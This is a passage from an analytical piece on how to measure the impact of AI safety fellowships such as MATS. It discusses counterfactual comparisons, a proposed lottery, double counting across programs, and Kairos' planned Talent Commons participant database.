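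The 10-point gap is the right figure for deciding whether to pay for more places at this fellowship, but not for estimating the effect of fellowships in general. The cost should also be adjusted for the places that rejected applicants would take elsewhere. If a place costs $50,000 and two thirds of rejected applicants would take a $30,000 place elsewhere, admitting someone saves $20,000 on average, so each extra job costs $300,000 instead of $500,000. If another applicant fills the place left empty, the funder saves nothing, but that applicant gets some training. Kline and Walters considered this possibility for preschools.

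An evaluator can also deliberately compare a program with a substitute. *Measuring What Counts*, an account of how the job-training organization Generation assesses itself, reports a study in India that compared Generation's graduates with people from government training programs for similar professions. Within 90 days, 66% of Generation's graduates had jobs, against 21% of the others. After 15 months the figures were 44% and 25%, so the gap had shrunk by more than half. This comparison would help a funder choose between the two kinds of program, provided that they had enrolled similar people.

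Because the cohorts are small, Thomas-Walters would like several programs to pool their data. Overlap also complicates this, because someone whom MATS rejected and ERA accepted would be in the comparison group for one program and a participant in the other. The researchers would have to match the two records, and names may not be enough.

### Kidd's objections, and her answers

Thomas-Walters replied that Kidd's point about acceleration could make her design easier. The time until someone's first role is observable, and it varies among people who all end up in the field, so a study could detect a delay even if everyone eventually found a job. The acceleration figures from MATS, which she suggested as a starting point, are less useful because they concern publications.

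Another commenter wanted MATS to choose randomly among its best applicants for one round. Kidd, who expects human-level AI soon, objected that every cohort counts and that weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he regards them as MATS's main clients. Results would also take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters answered that Kidd's urgency was a reason to study past applicants instead, since that would require no randomization and wouldn't weaken a cohort.

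That answers his objection about mentors. The retrospective study would still be weaker than a lottery, partly because a program could run it privately and publish the result only if it was flattering. One reply recommended publicly registering the outcomes and the analysis before anyone sees the data.

The commenter who proposed the lottery also suggested assigning applicants at random to one program or another. Nobody would go without training, and the study would be designed to compare substitute programs. But MATS's mentors would have to give up some control over whom they work with, which Kidd had refused.

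Someone who works with ML4Good raised a different objection. They wrote that a cohort of 15 is run mostly for its top three participants, who often have more impact than the rest combined, and that a study of people near the cutoff would never include them. Thomas-Walters thought the strongest applicants were the most likely to reach the field anyway, so the program might change less for them. Neither has evidence for their view. She conceded that her design gives an estimate only for people near the cutoff. That estimate helps a funder decide whether a program should admit 70 people instead of 60, but is a poor guide to whether the program should exist.

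Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving has conducted several highly detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact and shared none of them publicly. He expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. He also argued that Coefficient Giving employs most of the best evaluators in AI safety, so an independent analysis isn't necessarily better, though he would prefer one from a capable independent team. Others disagreed because choosing among grants is a different job from measuring what one program changed. Thomas-Walters asked for publication so that programs could learn from each other.

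These investigations may well be better than anything public. Coefficient Giving funds several steps of the same careers, so it could count each person once, but outsiders can't check whether it did. If it judged each grantee separately, its evaluations could each be excellent and together still credit the same researcher to several grants.

### A shared record of who attended what

Thomas-Walters wrote that most of the infrastructure for her study was already on the way. Kairos is building Talent Commons, which it calls a "consent-first database" of program participants and job applicants. The database is mainly for recruitment. Programs often learn who is promising but have no good way to share this, so Kairos wants employers and other programs to search the database. Kairos also hopes people will eventually use it to track programs' impact and to apply to several research programs with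 a single application.

Kairos' job advertisement *Contract Software Engineer* sought someone to build the database in three to five months, starting by the end of July 2026. It lists MATS, Horizon, Constellation, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours as examples of organizations that would use the database. The engineer would import records from the organizations' own systems, build a page where participants can see their data, and keep a log of who looks at what. *Head of Talent Operations*, Kairos' advertisement for a more senior post, makes the new hire responsible for signing up partners and keeping the data accurate. Kairos has been piloting the database with some American organizations and expects to add many more soon.

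Neither advertisement specifies whether a profile will list every program a person attended, but the design seems to allow it. The records come from several organizations, and participants can view everything on their profiles, which suggests one profile per person. The main technical risk is duplicate profiles. If Ruth joined the reading group with her university email address and applied to the fellowship with a personal one, someone has to notice that both records belong to her.

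A complete database would improve on Clay's work from LinkedIn by showing funders how many different people the programs' claims cover, and which of them attended a reading group or bootcamp that they don't mention in public. Double counting would then be easy to find and remove from the gross total. If several programs adopted the single application form, the database could also include people whom one program rejected and another accepted, whose records are needed for a comparison of near-misses.

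People can opt out of the database at any time, and someone who has left AI safety for finance has little reason to stay in a database for AI safety recruiters. If such people opt out more often than others, the programs' placement rates will look better than they are. Kairos would also keep records that funders might use to judge it and its competitors, so an outside body would be a better choice to analyze the records.

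In his exchange about the lottery, Kidd wondered whether somebody could build a database of everyone who works in AI safety and trace how they got there, to see whether MATS reliably makes a difference. Kidd's database would start from people who have jobs, while Talent Commons starts from people who attended programs or applied for something. It would include researchers who entered the field without any program, who are missing from every alumni list. But it would omit people who attended programs and never found a safety job, so it could make even a useless program look essential if most successful people happened to have attended it.

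Talent Commons would have the opposite gap, so the two would work better together. With both, one could compare how often people who attended different combinations of programs end up in the field. Those rates would still reflect who applied and whom the programs selected, as well as the programs' effects.
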